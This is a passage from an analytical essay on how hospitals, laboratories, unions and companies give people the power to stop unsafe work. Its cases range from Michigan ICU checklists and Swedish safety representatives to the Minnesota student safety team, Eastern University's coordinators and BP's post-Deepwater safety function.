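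Infections in the unit fell from 11.3 per 1,000 catheter-days (one catheter-day is one patient with a central line for one day) in early 1998 to zero in late 2002. In a comparison unit, which received only the hospital's general training on infection control, the rate fell from 5.7 to 1.6. The nurses' power cannot account for all of the improvement in the first unit, because they got it only in December 2001. By then the hospital had already trained its doctors, and the unit had put the supplies on one cart so that doctors no longer had to collect them from eight places. Staff had also started asking every day whether each patient still needed the line.

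Hospitals in Michigan then tried the same package on a much larger scale. Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006), in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, report results from 103 intensive care units, nearly all in that state. The median infection rate fell from 2.7 per 1,000 catheter-days to zero within three months. The mean, which a few units with high rates can pull up, fell from 7.7 to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. After adjusting for hospital type and size, the researchers estimated a 66% reduction.

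This result is impressive, but it does not isolate the effect of the power to stop a procedure. The units received that power together with the checklist, the cart, the training, the daily question about removing lines, and regular reports of their own infection rates, while also running a wider programme to improve their safety culture. The supply of antiseptic changed too. Before the project, 19% of the hospitals included the recommended one, chlorhexidine, in their central-line kits. Six weeks after the organisers wrote to the chief executives, 84% had it in stock. Pronovost and colleagues say they could not evaluate the components separately. They also had no money to observe the procedures, so they do not know how often anyone in Michigan stopped a doctor, or how often doctors followed the guidelines.

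The package as a whole may also not have caused the drop, because the study had no control group and 48 of the units supplied no baseline figures. Later research reduces this doubt. *Explaining Matching Michigan*, an ethnographic study of a patient safety programme, cites a randomised trial elsewhere in which hospitals using the programme improved faster than the general trend.

Separating the effect of the checklist from that of the power to stop would take another trial, in which some units get only the checklist and others get both. The two may well depend on each other. A nurse with only a checklist can record that the doctor did not wash his hands, but the patient may still get an infection. Nurses who can stop the procedure but have no checklist may have to argue about what counts as sterile with a doctor who has more training.

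Conditions in the hospital also made stopping unusually easy. The nurse was already at the bedside, the list of precautions was short, and few people would dispute that doctors should wash their hands. Many of the doctors inserting lines at Johns Hopkins were residents, so the nurse could call someone who outranked them. By contrast, a student who objects to a PI's experiment may be questioning a procedure that nobody has done before, and there may be no one in the building who outranks the PI.

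### Representatives with a legal right to stop work

The hospital gave the nurses their power. In Sweden, Australia and Ontario, the law gives certain worker representatives the power to stop work, and the employer cannot take that power away.

In Sweden, a workplace with at least five regular employees must have a safety representative (*skyddsombud*), whom the local union normally appoints, usually for three years. Under the Work Environment Act, a representative may halt work that poses an immediate and serious danger to life or health if the employer does not fix the problem when asked. The work stays halted until the national regulator, the Swedish Work Environment Authority, makes a decision, so a manager who disagrees cannot restart it, as a PI might. The law also protects representatives from liability for losses a stop causes, which matters if most good stops look unnecessary afterwards.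 A guide by the union Akavia (2025) also lists a right for representatives to keep their existing terms of employment.

A Swedish stop leaves a written record, unlike the oral warnings that scientists at Eastern preferred. The form provided by the paper workers' union Pappers, *Skyddsombudsstopp enligt 6 kap 7 § arbetsmiljölagen* (2024), has fields for the danger, the likely consequences of carrying on, and the exact time of the stop. It also records whether the representative spoke to management first and what management's position was, so a manager who dismissed a warning would have trouble denying it later.

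*Återrapportering av regeringsuppdraget om att fler ska vilja engagera sig som skyddsombud* (2024), a report to the Swedish government by the regulator Arbetsmiljöverket on how to recruit more safety representatives, adds up union figures to get a total of 95,977. That total doesn't show how often representatives stop work. Official figures would also miss many stops, because nobody has a reason to call the regulator when a manager fixes the problem straight away.

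The same report, which draws on focus groups with 54 people from unions and employers' organisations, suggests that representatives can lack authority despite their legal powers. Groups from the white-collar and graduate unions named lack of authority as one of the biggest obstacles, along with too little time and training. Blue-collar union groups said that people avoid the role because they fear falling out with their manager and colleagues. They added that representatives may be seen as troublemakers, which is risky for someone on an insecure contract. These are the opinions of people whom the organisations chose to send, but they fit the model. The law makes it more likely that a stop will hold and protects representatives from some of the consequences of calling one, but a boss can still be unfriendly for years without breaking the law. Many postdocs are on short contracts and would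 have the same worry.

Australia's model Work Health and Safety Act, which most of the country has adopted, gives a similar power to health and safety representatives elected by their colleagues. A representative can direct colleagues to stop work if they face a serious risk from an immediate or imminent hazard. The representative must consult the employer first unless the danger is too urgent. Only representatives who have completed approved training have the power.

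In Ontario, by contrast, stopping dangerous work under the Occupational Health and Safety Act usually takes two trained members of the workplace's safety committee, one representing workers and one representing management. One of them can act alone only in special cases, for example if the employer has agreed to this in writing. A manager can't easily call a stop frivolous when a management representative has agreed to it, but getting that agreement takes time. In the case of the postdoc who sees a colleague about to transfer a flammable liquid without protective clothing, an Australian representative at the next bench could act immediately, while an Ontario representative would probably not find the other committee member before the transfer finished.

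### Halting a whole laboratory from above

A director or government department can also order a stand-down, which stops all work at once. This doesn't require courage from junior staff, and it gets everyone's attention, but it stops safe work as well as dangerous work.

The best-known case is the 2004 shutdown of Los Alamos National Laboratory, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. Its director, Peter Nanos, suspended nearly all work that July after two disks of classified data appeared to be missing and a laser injured a student intern's eye. Groups had to review their hazards and procedures before they could resume. Low-risk work resumed first, and the last activities restarted in early 2005. By then investigators had concluded that the missing disks had never existed and the records were wrong. The laboratory dismissed several employees, and Nanos left in 2005.

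The exact cost of the stand-down is unknown. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2005 that the laboratory estimated it at about $121 million, while the agency overseeing the laboratory estimated as much as $370 million. The eye injury was a real safety failure and the reviews may have prevented others, but even by the lower estimate, the stand-down cost as much as 121,000 unnecessary small stops at the model's $1,000 per delay.

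A more recent stand-down began on 29 April 2025 at the Integrated Research Facility at Fort Detrick, Maryland, where the National Institutes of Health (NIH) studies dangerous viruses such as Ebola and Lassa. Schemmel (2025), in *HHS halts work at high-risk infectious disease lab following repeated safety violations*, reported for Fox News that the Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, had stopped all research there and restricted access to essential staff. An unnamed official told him that a researcher had poked holes in another researcher's protective equipment after a lovers' quarrel, and that the facility had since fired the person responsible. The official also mentioned an earlier incident, in November, and blamed a poor safety culture that the previous administration had allowed. That last claim is political and comes from an anonymous source, so it deserves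 some caution.

A department spokesman said that the pause in research would last until "we can correct the safety culture at this facility", a much vaguer condition than those in ordinary stop-work rules. A safety officer can check whether a laboratory has bought flame-resistant coats, but it is hard to say when a culture has become good enough, so the decision to restart rests almost entirely on the judgment of whoever ordered the halt.

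The department also put the facility's director on administrative leave. According to the official, she did not immediately report the incident to her superiors, which delayed the response. If that is accurate, it was a serious failure at a facility that holds deadly viruses. But a stand-down also gives the next director a reason not to report a problem, since telling headquarters about one sabotaged suit could close the whole facility.

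## Safety representatives drawn from the researchers themselves

Laboratory safety representatives are often in the laboratory when something goes wrong, while the people who order a stand-down rarely are. Most representatives are graduate students or postdocs with experiments of their own. Many American universities call them laboratory safety officers, though they have no authority over anyone. Unlike elected representatives in Australia, they have no special legal power to direct colleagues to stop work.

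### What a representative does

The best-documented representatives are at the University of Minnesota, where every research group in the departments of chemistry and of chemical engineering and materials science has one or two. According to Bader (2021), in *The Joint Safety Team at the University of Minnesota, Twin Cities*, the PI appoints a student or postdoc who has expressed interest. Groups typically pair a first- or second-year student with someone more senior, who can pass on what they know before leaving. Representatives serve for one or two years, according to Adrahtas, Bresnahan and colleagues (2025) in *Semi-Quantitative Indicators of Safety Culture Evolution Through Graduate Researcher Led Initiatives*.

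Safety representatives' routine work is modest. *Resources for Improving Safety Culture, Training, and Awareness in the Academic Laboratory* (Bruch, 2022) describes representatives who help manage hazardous waste, test safety equipment and carry messages between the PI, the group and the safety office. At Minnesota and the University of North Carolina, they periodically flush the eyewash stations and record each check on a nearby sign. The University of Chicago had given its representatives no formal description of their duties until a student safety team surveyed them and noticed the gap (Zinn, *Lessons Learned from the Creation and Development of a Researcher-Led Safety Organization*).

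Suppose a representative finds that a colleague keeps unlabelled bottles of chemical waste. She can ask him to label them and, if he refuses, tell the PI. If the PI doesn't care either, she has to go outside the group. Minnesota tells representatives who think their laboratory is unsafe to contact the safety office and the department's safety committee, and APLU's *Recommendations* says students should be able to raise concerns with either. The Minnesota safety office can inspect the laboratory, and the group must then fix whatever the inspectors find and report the corrections online. That would probably get the bottles labelled, but in a group of eight people the PI could easily guess who called.

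The representative's main advantage is knowing how her colleagues work, including which steps they skip when they are in a hurry. They may also find her easier to talk to than an inspector, though the evidence for this is limited. Miller and Tyler, in *Impact of a pilot laboratory safety team workshop*, asked 15 students whom they would be comfortable approaching with safety questions. On a five-point scale, colleagues averaged 4.73, PIs 4.66 and safety professionals 4.40. The differences are small, and the students had chosen to attend a safety workshop, so they may have had unusually supportive PIs.

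Representatives lack rank, even among students. In surveys, Minnesota's researchers gave two main reasons for not correcting a labmate, which were the labmate's seniority and a sense that the practice was not too dangerous. Representatives also lack time. One student told the National Research Council that "time is thesis", because every hour away from the bench delays graduation. Safety work also earns little credit. In a discussion of Bruch's chapter, a former representative from North Carolina said the role had done nothing to advance his or her degree.

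### The Joint Safety Team and its imitators

Minnesota's representatives organised themselves with help from industry. Dow Chemical scientists working on joint projects in university laboratories were surprised by the conditions there and asked their headquarters whether the company could help. In 2012 Dow began a safety programme with three universities, including Minnesota.

Minnesota already required each laboratory to have a representative. Martin, Miller and Pinkhassik, in *Starting and Sustaining a Laboratory Safety Team (LST)*, describe how the leaders of the two departments recruited seven volunteers from among these representatives to assess safety practices and attitudes with mentors from Dow. The volunteers became the Joint Safety Team. The Minnesota Daily reported that some professors thought the project was unnecessary or took too much time, though Kathryn McGarry, a graduate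 student involved, said that support was improving. McGarry, Hurley and colleagues described the team's first year in *Student Involvement in Improving the Culture of Safety in Academic Laboratories* (2013), which later teams used as a model.

An administrative committee runs the team, with a student or postdoc as president and a member of the safety office as adviser. It has four committees under it. The education committee trains representatives at events every other month during the academic year. The publicity committee puts up posters, including a series for toilet stalls. A newer committee works with schools, companies and other colleges. The Analysis and Compliance committee surveys both departments and organises peer walkthroughs.

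In a peer walkthrough, representatives from three or four laboratories visit one another and score each laboratory from 1 ("Needs Attention") to 5 ("Exemplary") on about 13 items, such as labels, waste and protective equipment. They have to justify any 4 or 5 with a comment or a photograph. The PI and the group then see the results. The best laboratory in each department gets an engraved plaque. The lowest-scoring laboratories don't have to follow the suggestions they receive, but Bader reports that they generally do.

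The team nearly had to start again in 2015, when the students who had visited Dow were graduating and some PIs were complaining about lost research time. The department heads agreed to fund the team, and committee members now receive $200 a semester. That costs about $8,000 a year for four committees of five people. Posters, food and awards have cost roughly another $1,500. This is very cheap for about 50 research groups, although it excludes the representatives' unpaid hours.

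Eight years after the Minnesota team began, Martin and colleagues found 16 active teams at American universities, including Yale, Northwestern and Texas A&M, and interviewed their leaders. Nearly all the teams were in chemistry or closely related departments. The idea spread through visits, conference workshops and companies that recruit chemists. ExxonMobil started a programme like Dow's after one of its technicians read about Dow's in a magazine. In 2022 undergraduates from the University of Wisconsin–Eau Claire joined a Minnesota walkthrough while setting up their own committee, according to the University of Minnesota's *Joint Safety Team hosts visit of U of Wisconsin, and Safety Workshop* (2022).

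Other teams went dormant, and the 16 still active had problems too. The most common was recruiting members, followed by disorganisation, limited faculty support and a sense that they weren't achieving much. Several had set up systems for reporting near misses, but few people used them. Students feared retaliation, and anonymous forms did not reassure them because the details of an incident would reveal who had been there.

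### What the studies measured

Researchers have published little data on whether these programmes make laboratories safer. The three most detailed studies come from people who helped run the programmes.

| Study | Sample | Outcome | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adrahtas and colleagues, University of Minnesota | An average of 51 research groups in each of 19 semesters, 2012–2022 | Peer walkthrough scores; survey answers about speaking up | None, though the safety office's own inspections provide a rough check |
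| Miller and Tyler, national workshop | 15 students at a three-hour session in 2018 | Confidence and opinions, just before and after | None |
| Zinn, University of Chicago | 12 laboratories that volunteered for a trial walkthrough in 2019 | Participation; no published safety results | None |

At Minnesota, the share of "Needs Attention" scores in inspections fell by about half between the first walkthrough, in fall 2012, and the second, and kept falling each semester until late 2014. The first drop is hard to interpret because the team changed its form at the same time, replacing a choice between acceptable and not acceptable with three grades. The later declines are better evidence of improvement because the grading scale stayed the same. After that, the team revised the scoring several more times, and average scores stayed fairly steady.

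A change in scoring explains much of the decline in "Exemplary" scores over the decade, though Adrahtas and colleagues suggest it shows that representatives became stricter judges. In fall 2017, the team began cutting high scores that came without a written justification or photograph, and the share of "Exemplary" scores dropped by 16% that semester.

During the pandemic, in the 2020–21 academic year, representatives scored their own laboratories to avoid visiting others. When most went back to scoring each other's in fall 2021, the share of below-acceptable scores doubled from the previous semester, and the average score fell to 69% of the maximum, the lowest on record. The average recovered to 78% by the following spring. The drop suggests that people overlook problems in their own laboratories, although laboratories were also emptier during the pandemic and may have had fewer problems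 to find.

Professional inspectors are harsher than peers. More than a fifth of the laboratories failed half of the items on the safety office's list. In fall 2021, peers gave low marks to that many laboratories on only one item, the age of chemical waste, and this was partly because the students' standard for old waste was stricter than the safety office's. They later relaxed it. The two checklists differ, so the comparison is inexact, but replacing professional inspections with student ones would be unwise. The safety office's records start in 2015, three years after the team did, so they can't show what the laboratories were like before the team started.

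Walkthrough scores were nearly always better in spring than in fall. Groups may fix the problems their peers find in the fall and then slip back over the summer, when the team does no walkthroughs. But summer also brings new and untrained people into the laboratories, which could produce the same pattern even if the walkthroughs had no effect.

Evidence on attitudes is weaker. In the first two Minnesota surveys, 55% of respondents said they would definitely or probably talk to a colleague who was working unsafely. The team then reworded the question, so later answers are not directly comparable. The share who would speak up, or had done so, was well above its long-run average in four semesters between 2017 and early 2020, but it has been below average since the pandemic began. Adrahtas and colleagues nevertheless conclude that more researchers would speak up. In 2018, after several people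 had written in the same complaint, the team added an answer for people who had said things in the past "but it hasn't helped". The combined figure appears to count these people as speaking up, which is accurate, though their answer is discouraging.

The workshop made students more confident that they could teach others about chemical safety. Miller and Tyler measured a rise of 1.1 standard deviations (p = 0.002), a large effect. The students' opinion of their own universities fell, probably because they had just heard what other universities do. Their comfort in encouraging labmates to work more safely did not change significantly, and this attitude matters most if trained students are to influence their labs. With 15 students, the survey could have missed a modest effect. The second questionnaire came straight after the session, so nobody knows whether the confidence lasted.

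The 12 laboratories that volunteered at Chicago were about a quarter of those in the two departments, and presumably not the least safe. Zinn says that sign-ups nearly doubled for the next round, which was cancelled because of the pandemic. The increase is evidence that researchers liked either the event or its $500 first prize. The team also surveyed researchers about safety but could not publish the answers, because it had not asked the university's ethics board beforehand.

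None of the three studies measured injuries. Serious accidents are too rare for one department to learn much from its own count, and a rise in reported accidents may only mean that people have become more willing to report them. Minnesota had a serious accident in December 2020, eight years into the team's work. According to a participant in the journal club discussion published with Bader's account, a researcher had run a familiar reaction with two new ingredients, and had felt safe because it had gone well with other ingredients on a similar scale. It detonated, and the researcher, who was not wearing a lab coat, suffered cuts and burns.

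The explosion shows a limit of peer walkthroughs. Visitors can notice a missing lab coat if they come on the right day, but they cannot tell from labels and waste bottles that next month's reaction will explode. The team's members felt that they had failed, though one explosion does not show that they did. Many of the representatives were angry that it took months before the team could tell them what had happened.

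### Does the job protect the PI or the student?

Critics worry that PIs will leave safety to the representatives. One reader of Bruch's chapter had too often seen PIs appoint a representative to "wash their hands of responsibility", and another wondered whether universities were giving students work that belonged to the safety office. The PI remains formally responsible, but the person dealing with a safety problem may be a second-year student whose salary, degree and next job depend on the PI.

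A student safety officer depends on the PI, which gives her an incentive to avoid raising problems that would upset him. She will happily flush the eyewash station, because nobody objects to it, but she will be much slower to tell the PI that his favourite postdoc is taking dangerous shortcuts. The title does not make her less dependent on him, and it may even make things worse, since people will blame her if she misses something.

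Supporters reply that representatives do not have to act alone. In a walkthrough, anyone who gives a laboratory a low score is from another group and does not work for its PI. Anonymous surveys let a team take a complaint to the department head as the view of many students. At Minnesota, teaching assistants said in the survey that they had not been properly trained for medical emergencies in teaching laboratories, and they got a step-by-step procedure. At the University of Connecticut, students used surveys to convince a sceptical faculty committee that students wanted safety training, provided it dealt with the hazards they faced.

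This is a good reply for problems that affect many laboratories and can wait until next semester. In the earlier model of speaking up, a team reduces the personal burden of conflict by spreading it over many people. A team does much less for a student who sees something dangerous at the next bench, because she still has to speak up alone. Another reader of Bruch's chapter pointed out that the bottom-up approach works well with departmental support, but not if the head of the department doesn't care.

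### Terms, pay and a way around the PI

A term of one or two years is a compromise between losing representatives just as they become good at the job and leaving one student to nag colleagues about safety for most of a PhD. Overlapping terms help, as with Minnesota's pairs of junior and senior representatives, but the team as a whole still lost momentum for a while after its first generation graduated. One university deals with this by paying a final-year student a teaching assistant's wage to manage its team.

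Pay elsewhere is small and goes mainly to organisers. A Minnesota committee member attends about five meetings a semester and does one to three hours of other work a month, so the $200 stipend comes to between $10 and $20 an hour. Chicago pays its ten board members $500 a quarter. Ordinary Minnesota representatives, who have to remind labmates to wear goggles and may have to argue with the PI, get no stipend unless they also sit on a committee. It would make more sense to pay them too, or at least give them formal credit. Minnesota's chemistry department already covers laboratory safety in each graduate student's annual review, which would be an obvious place to record the work.

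Money and credit will not help a representative much if she can complain only to the PI. At a minimum, she needs a phone number for the safety office. It would also help if someone other than the PI chose her, as the union does in Sweden, because a PI could pick someone agreeable. The National Research Council suggests a more radical change: making students less dependent on their PI's grants. A representative whose salary came from the department could call the safety office without worrying about losing her pay, although she would still need the PI's reference.

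## Professional safety staff placed inside departments

A department safety coordinator is a paid safety professional who works inside one academic department or divides their time between a few small ones. Like student representatives, coordinators are close enough to the work to see how researchers do it. They avoid the main weaknesses of student representatives because they have no thesis to finish and don't need references from the PIs whose laboratories they inspect.

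*Governing the gap* (Huising and Silbey, 2011) follows the coordinators whom Eastern University hired when it built its new safety management system. It draws on the same six years of fieldwork as their 2013 study of how the system was designed, but concentrates on what happened afterwards, in department meetings and in the coordinators' meetings with one another.

### The coordinators at Eastern

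Before the new system, Eastern's specialists dealt with laboratories directly. Once responsibility for compliance passed to the academic side, the university wanted the specialists to provide general training, manage waste contracts and advise on unusual risks. Somebody still had to check that more than 500 laboratories followed the rules from day to day, so Eastern created the coordinator role.

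Coordinators reported to the department chair, who took little interest unless there had been an accident or a recurring violation. Huising and Silbey do not say whose budget paid the salaries, though this could matter a lot. A department that pays for a coordinator can cut the post if the coordinator becomes a nuisance. If the central safety office pays, researchers may see the coordinator as an inspector based in their building.

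The system's manual listed half a page of responsibilities for coordinators but only three scheduled duties. They had to inspect the department's laboratories twice a year, attend a monthly meeting run by the safety office, and meet the department's laboratory representatives at least once a year. That is not much contact with the people who know the laboratories best, although a representative could also call in the coordinator when a PI would not listen. Coordinators also co-chaired their departments' safety committees, but most of these met no more than once a semester.

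The people Eastern hired had worked in laboratories but were not experts in any particular hazard. The biology coordinator, for example, had been a technician at a local research hospital. Most of the specialists saw the coordinators as unqualified interlopers and ignored them as much as they could. One asked whether the coordinators would ever be able to do a specialist's job. Others had lived through several management fads and expected this one to pass too.

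The coordinators badly needed the specialists' help because the written guidance was nearly useless. One item on the checklist was whether researchers stored chemicals "appropriately when not in use". The checklist didn't define "appropriately" or specify whether a bottle was "not in use" after five minutes or several hours.

Corridors caused similar trouble. City rules required main corridors to be free of obstruction, but inspectors could use their judgment, and Eastern's corridors were full of freezers, bicycles, centrifuges and experiments in progress. A city inspector had recently emptied a whole building until he was satisfied with its corridors. Emptying a building can ruin experiments, so nervous scientists begged the coordinators to find out what inspectors would accept. When one coordinator asked a safety specialist how many feet had to be clear, the specialist said it depended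 on the corridor, the people, the building and sometimes even the city block. This was probably true, but it didn't help the coordinator answer the scientists.

### What can go down the drain

The coordinators eventually worked out their own approach, which Huising and Silbey call relational regulation. The coordinators keep practice close to the rules by understanding how the organisation's people, habits and buildings depend on one another, and they accept that no laboratory will ever follow every rule perfectly. Huising and Silbey divide the approach into four practices and illustrate them with a researcher's question about what could go down a laboratory sink.

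*Narrating the gap* means talking with colleagues about situations where the rules do not settle what to do. A senior administrator had set up weekly meetings for the coordinators, partly as a confidential place to complain about PIs. Within half an hour of the first meeting, they were comparing problems instead. When the drain question came up, several of them found they had received conflicting advice. A biosafety specialist had told one coordinator to sterilise animal waste with bleach, but also that bleach could not go down the drain. Another coordinator warned that this specialist knew biosafety well but tended to forget the sewer and waste regulations.

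*Inquiring without constraint* means asking anyone who might know, whatever their job title. One coordinator's spouse said that a 10% bleach solution was enough to decontaminate blood. After seeing researchers soak blood for anywhere from one to 30 minutes, the coordinators did more research and settled on 20. They also noticed scientists pouring chemical waste into small sinks inside the fume hoods. The scientists explained that a treatment system downstairs would purify it, a belief the coordinators called "alchemy in the basement". The specialists were reluctant to discuss plumbing, so a coordinator who knew someone in the facilities department went to find out where the pipes led.

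*Integrating pluralistic accounts* means fitting conflicting reports into a single picture. The alchemy was partly real, because one old building had once had its own treatment facility, and several buildings from the 1960s had tanks of limestone chips that neutralised acid. Some older buildings drained into those tanks. Over the next 40 years, renovations removed some of the tanks and disconnected some of the pipes. Scientists who moved to another building kept their pouring habits and taught them to their students. The specialists knew about many of these differences and adjusted their advice to each building, but they had never explained why the advice varied. As a result, a practice that was legal in one building spread to buildings with no treatment.

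*Crafting pragmatic accommodations* means settling on a rule that people can follow, then adjusting it where local conditions differ. The coordinators pushed for a sticker above laboratory sinks listing the 11 categories of substances that researchers may pour away. Everything else goes into a bottle for a waste contractor. The specialists objected, correctly, that no single rule could suit every laboratory and that this one would create unnecessary waste. But the coordinators thought more people would follow a simple rule, and they could still make exceptions, for example where a fume hood's drain really did lead to a treatment tank.

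Huising and Silbey do not report how many researchers obeyed the sticker. The sticker probably helped, since "only these 11 things" is much easier to remember than the history of a building's pipes.

### The conditions behind it

Huising and Silbey consider three conditions necessary for relational regulation. First, outsiders must be able to check the results, and at Eastern the Environmental Protection Agency had promised to return. Second, coordinators need slack time, since someone with a full schedule of inspections could not have spent weeks tracing pipes. The third condition is what they call "macromanagement", the opposite of micromanagement. Nobody told the coordinators how to do their job, so they could ask anyone questions, including people at hospitals and other universities.

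One case is not enough to show that all of these conditions are necessary, because Eastern had them throughout and Huising and Silbey did not study a university that lacked one of them. There is better evidence that they are not sufficient, since some coordinators working under the same conditions stayed on the edge of the group and a few took no part in it. Several of those who took no part left within months.

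Slack time would be the hardest condition to defend in a budget. Senior administrators noticed that some coordinators were very good, but they credited individual talent and missed the collaboration behind it. An administrator who saw only three scheduled duties in a coordinator's calendar might reasonably assign them a second department. The coordinator would still carry out every inspection, but would have no time to find out why researchers trusted the drains.

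### Bold with the safety office, deferential to professors

The drain rule is some evidence that relational regulation means more than letting researchers do what they like, because it was stricter than the law required in some laboratories. But it was an easy case, since researchers had asked for an answer and following it took little more than a bottle and a label. Neither the corridor case nor the drain rule shows a coordinator overcoming resistance from a determined PI.

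The coordinators' manner suggests that they would have found this difficult. They were careful and deferential with faculty, and wanted to be seen as colleagues who teach people and remind them of the rules. They argued freely with the leaders of the safety office and criticised them. Huising and Silbey write that the coordinators were unafraid because their academic departments supported them. The post thus gave them leverage over the safety office, which had to produce the simple rule it had opposed, but much less over the professors whose support they relied on. If a PI refused to cooperate, a coordinator could only persist or escalate, because only committees could suspend a laboratory's work.

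*From Enforcer to Partner*, Gaulin's (2026) article for Lab Manager, describes a similarly friendly approach at UC Davis Health in California, where safety staff support about 110 PIs. Marvin Flores, who administers the programme, sends laboratories the checklist in advance and stays longer than a normal inspection would take, asking whether their hazards have changed. He tells researchers that it is a "friendly inspection" and that they are all on the same team. The article reports that outside inspectors later found significantly fewer problems, but it is based on Flores's own talk and gives no numbers. Laboratories that know the questions beforehand should do better at inspections, whether or not they work more safely the rest of the year. Still, a researcher is more likely to mention a new hazard to Flores than to an inspector who arrives unannounced.

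The Eastern study also does not establish whether coordinators prevent accidents. Huising and Silbey traced more than 30 compliance questions from start to resolution, but they did not count injuries. Their main outcome is that the Environmental Protection Agency returned in the seventh year, declared Eastern compliant and ended the legal settlement. The agency accepted that researchers did not always follow every rule, because the university now had a way to find violations and respond to them. The agency was judging the management system, and a university could meet that standard without having fewer accidents.

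Eastern's earlier record left little room for improvement anyway, because the university had recorded no spills, leaks or improper disposal of hazardous materials before the agency's first inspection in 1999. But the coordinators found that researchers had been pouring waste into drains without knowing whether anything treated it. This had not been recorded as improper disposal because nobody had checked for it, so the earlier record looks less impressive.

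### Independent, involved, informed and informative

The coordinators were close to researchers and dependent on their goodwill. David Woods of Ohio State University argues that a safety organisation needs both closeness and independence. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing its crew of seven, investigators concluded that NASA had failed to balance safety against intense pressure to keep to its schedule. Congressional staff then asked Woods how to design a better safety organisation, and his answer became a book chapter, *How to Design a Safety Organization* (2006).

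Woods answered that safety staff must be independent, involved, informed and informative. To be independent enough to challenge what senior managers believe about risk, they need separate funding and leaders who report to someone outside the normal chain of command. Involved staff take part in everyday decisions, such as whether to waive a technical standard or whether a system is ready to operate. To be informed, they have to find out how people really do the work, and to be informative, they have to use that knowledge to change the organisation's priorities.

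Woods says that these requirements conflict. For example, independence can conflict with involvement. Suppose a refinery's managers meet every morning and sometimes postpone a pump inspection. A safety specialist at head office has no stake in the refinery's schedule and would object, but hears about the postponement weeks later, if at all. A specialist who attends the meeting hears about it immediately. But the managers invite her because she is helpful and understands their problems, and if she objects every morning, they may start making the decision before she arrives.

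Woods describes the usual result as "cold water and an empty gun". Safety staff raise doubts that hold up a project (the cold water), but when its managers ask how to fix the problem without missing their deadlines, the safety staff have nothing to offer (the empty gun). The managers gradually shut them out and leave them to compile irrelevant statistics. Woods proposes giving safety staff a substantial budget of their own, which they could spend on new training, for instance. Managers would presumably be happier to have the specialist at the morning meeting if she could help pay for a new pump.

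Woods also compares safety to a shared fishery. Each manager who takes a small shortcut uses up some of the safety margin that everyone depends on, just as each boat that takes a few more fish depletes the shared stock. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that communities often manage such resources well through several overlapping authorities, and that central control tends to work badly. Woods concludes that local managers and a partly independent safety organisation should share authority. The comparison is imperfect because fishers notice when their catch shrinks, whereas a refinery can lose most of its safety margin and still run normally until it explodes.

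Woods argues from accident investigations and analogies, and does not compare organisations that have the four properties with others that lack them. But failures on both sides are easy to find. A safety tutorial from MIT describes a "culture of paperwork", in which a separate group writes most of the safety analysis. This group is independent but not involved, because it has little contact with the people who design and operate the system, and so has little effect on design or operation.

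### How embedded staff come to accept the unit's risks

The opposite failure, involvement without independence, is harder to notice because it happens slowly. In the refinery example, suppose each postponement raises the pump's chance of failure by a tenth. The specialist agreed to the last postponement and nothing happened, and this one is only slightly worse, so she agrees again. After ten postponements, the risk is about 2.6 times what it was. An outsider who compared the pump with the original inspection schedule would be alarmed, but the specialist compares each week with the week before. She has never given in to pressure, and she may sincerely believe that the pump is fine.

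A safety manager's boss also influences what she considers reasonable. Monteiro, Hopkins and Frutuoso e Melo, in *How do organizational structures impact operational safety?* (2020), look at safety managers who work in a business unit and answer both to its leader and to a corporate head of safety. In practice, one boss usually chooses the safety manager, sets the goals and judges the results, while the other is just someone to consult. If the unit's leader is the real boss, the safety manager will want that leader's approval, partly for the bonus but also because people like their boss to value their contribution. In a business unit, a valuable contribution can easily come to mean helping to keep production going.

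Monteiro and colleagues argue that leaving safety decisions to individual units makes major accidents more likely, and in a companion paper they propose a more centralised and independent structure. They did their fieldwork in 2016 and 2017 at a single oil and gas company, which they chose because its safety function was highly decentralised. They had no centralised company for comparison, so they can show that this company had problems but not that a different structure would have prevented them.

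Eastern's coordinators seem to be a counterexample, since they reported to departments and still did useful work. This is probably because they faced a different kind of problem. Researchers didn't know what they could pour down the drain and were glad to have someone find out. In an oil company, everyone may know that a pump needs repair but disagree about whether to stop production to fix it. At $100 a barrel, a platform that produces 50,000 barrels a day would lose $5 million in sales each day it stood idle. A friendly specialist with good local knowledge is ideal for answering questions about waste disposal, but an oil platform may need someone who can overrule its manager.

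### BP's specialists with the right to intervene

BP tried to create such people. In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and caused a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Monteiro and colleagues, summarising earlier work by Andrew Hopkins, describe BP at the time as one of the most decentralised of the big oil companies. Engineers answered to the managers of their local units, who could weigh a proposed safety improvement against cost and production before any senior engineer considered it. Corporate experts issued guidelines but did not check whether the units followed them.

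An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005. The refinery had a manager for process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases, who understood the danger but was poorly placed to act on it. Engineers Ireland's *Texas City refinery explosion* explains that this manager had no direct line to the site's leader and reported to a health and safety manager who neither understood process safety nor had much interest in learning. The health and safety manager concentrated on personal safety, meaning accidents such as slips and falls, which was the only safety measure in the incentive scheme.

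In September 2010, BP's incoming chief executive, Bob Dudley, announced a new Safety and Operational Risk function. EHS Today's *BP Creates New Safety and Risk Division* (2010) reported that the function would have authority to intervene in all aspects of BP's technical activities and would place its own experts in operating units, including refineries and exploration projects. It would also audit whether units met common standards. Its head, Mark Bly, reported directly to Dudley.

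PropertyCasualty360 (2011) reported that the function would have more than 500 specialists to "guide, advise and, if necessary, intervene", and that they could stop operations and have problems corrected. This authority is much stronger than any that Eastern's coordinators had.

| Woods's property | Coordinators at Eastern | BP's function |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Weak: they reported to the department chair and relied on professors' goodwill | Stronger: specialists belonged to a separate function whose head reported to the chief executive |
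| Involved | Strong: they answered researchers' everyday questions | Strong on paper: specialists worked inside the operating units |
| Informed | Strong: they learned from researchers, facilities staff and one another | Probably strong: specialists could see the work and audit it |
| Informative | Mixed: they changed the drain rule, but senior managers did not see how | Unclear: the head could warn the chief executive directly, but public accounts say little about the warnings |

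BP's design still falls short of Woods's standard of independence because the function answered to the chief executive, who was also responsible for profits. But the design did separate the specialists from the managers of individual units, who had the most immediate reason to keep a platform running.

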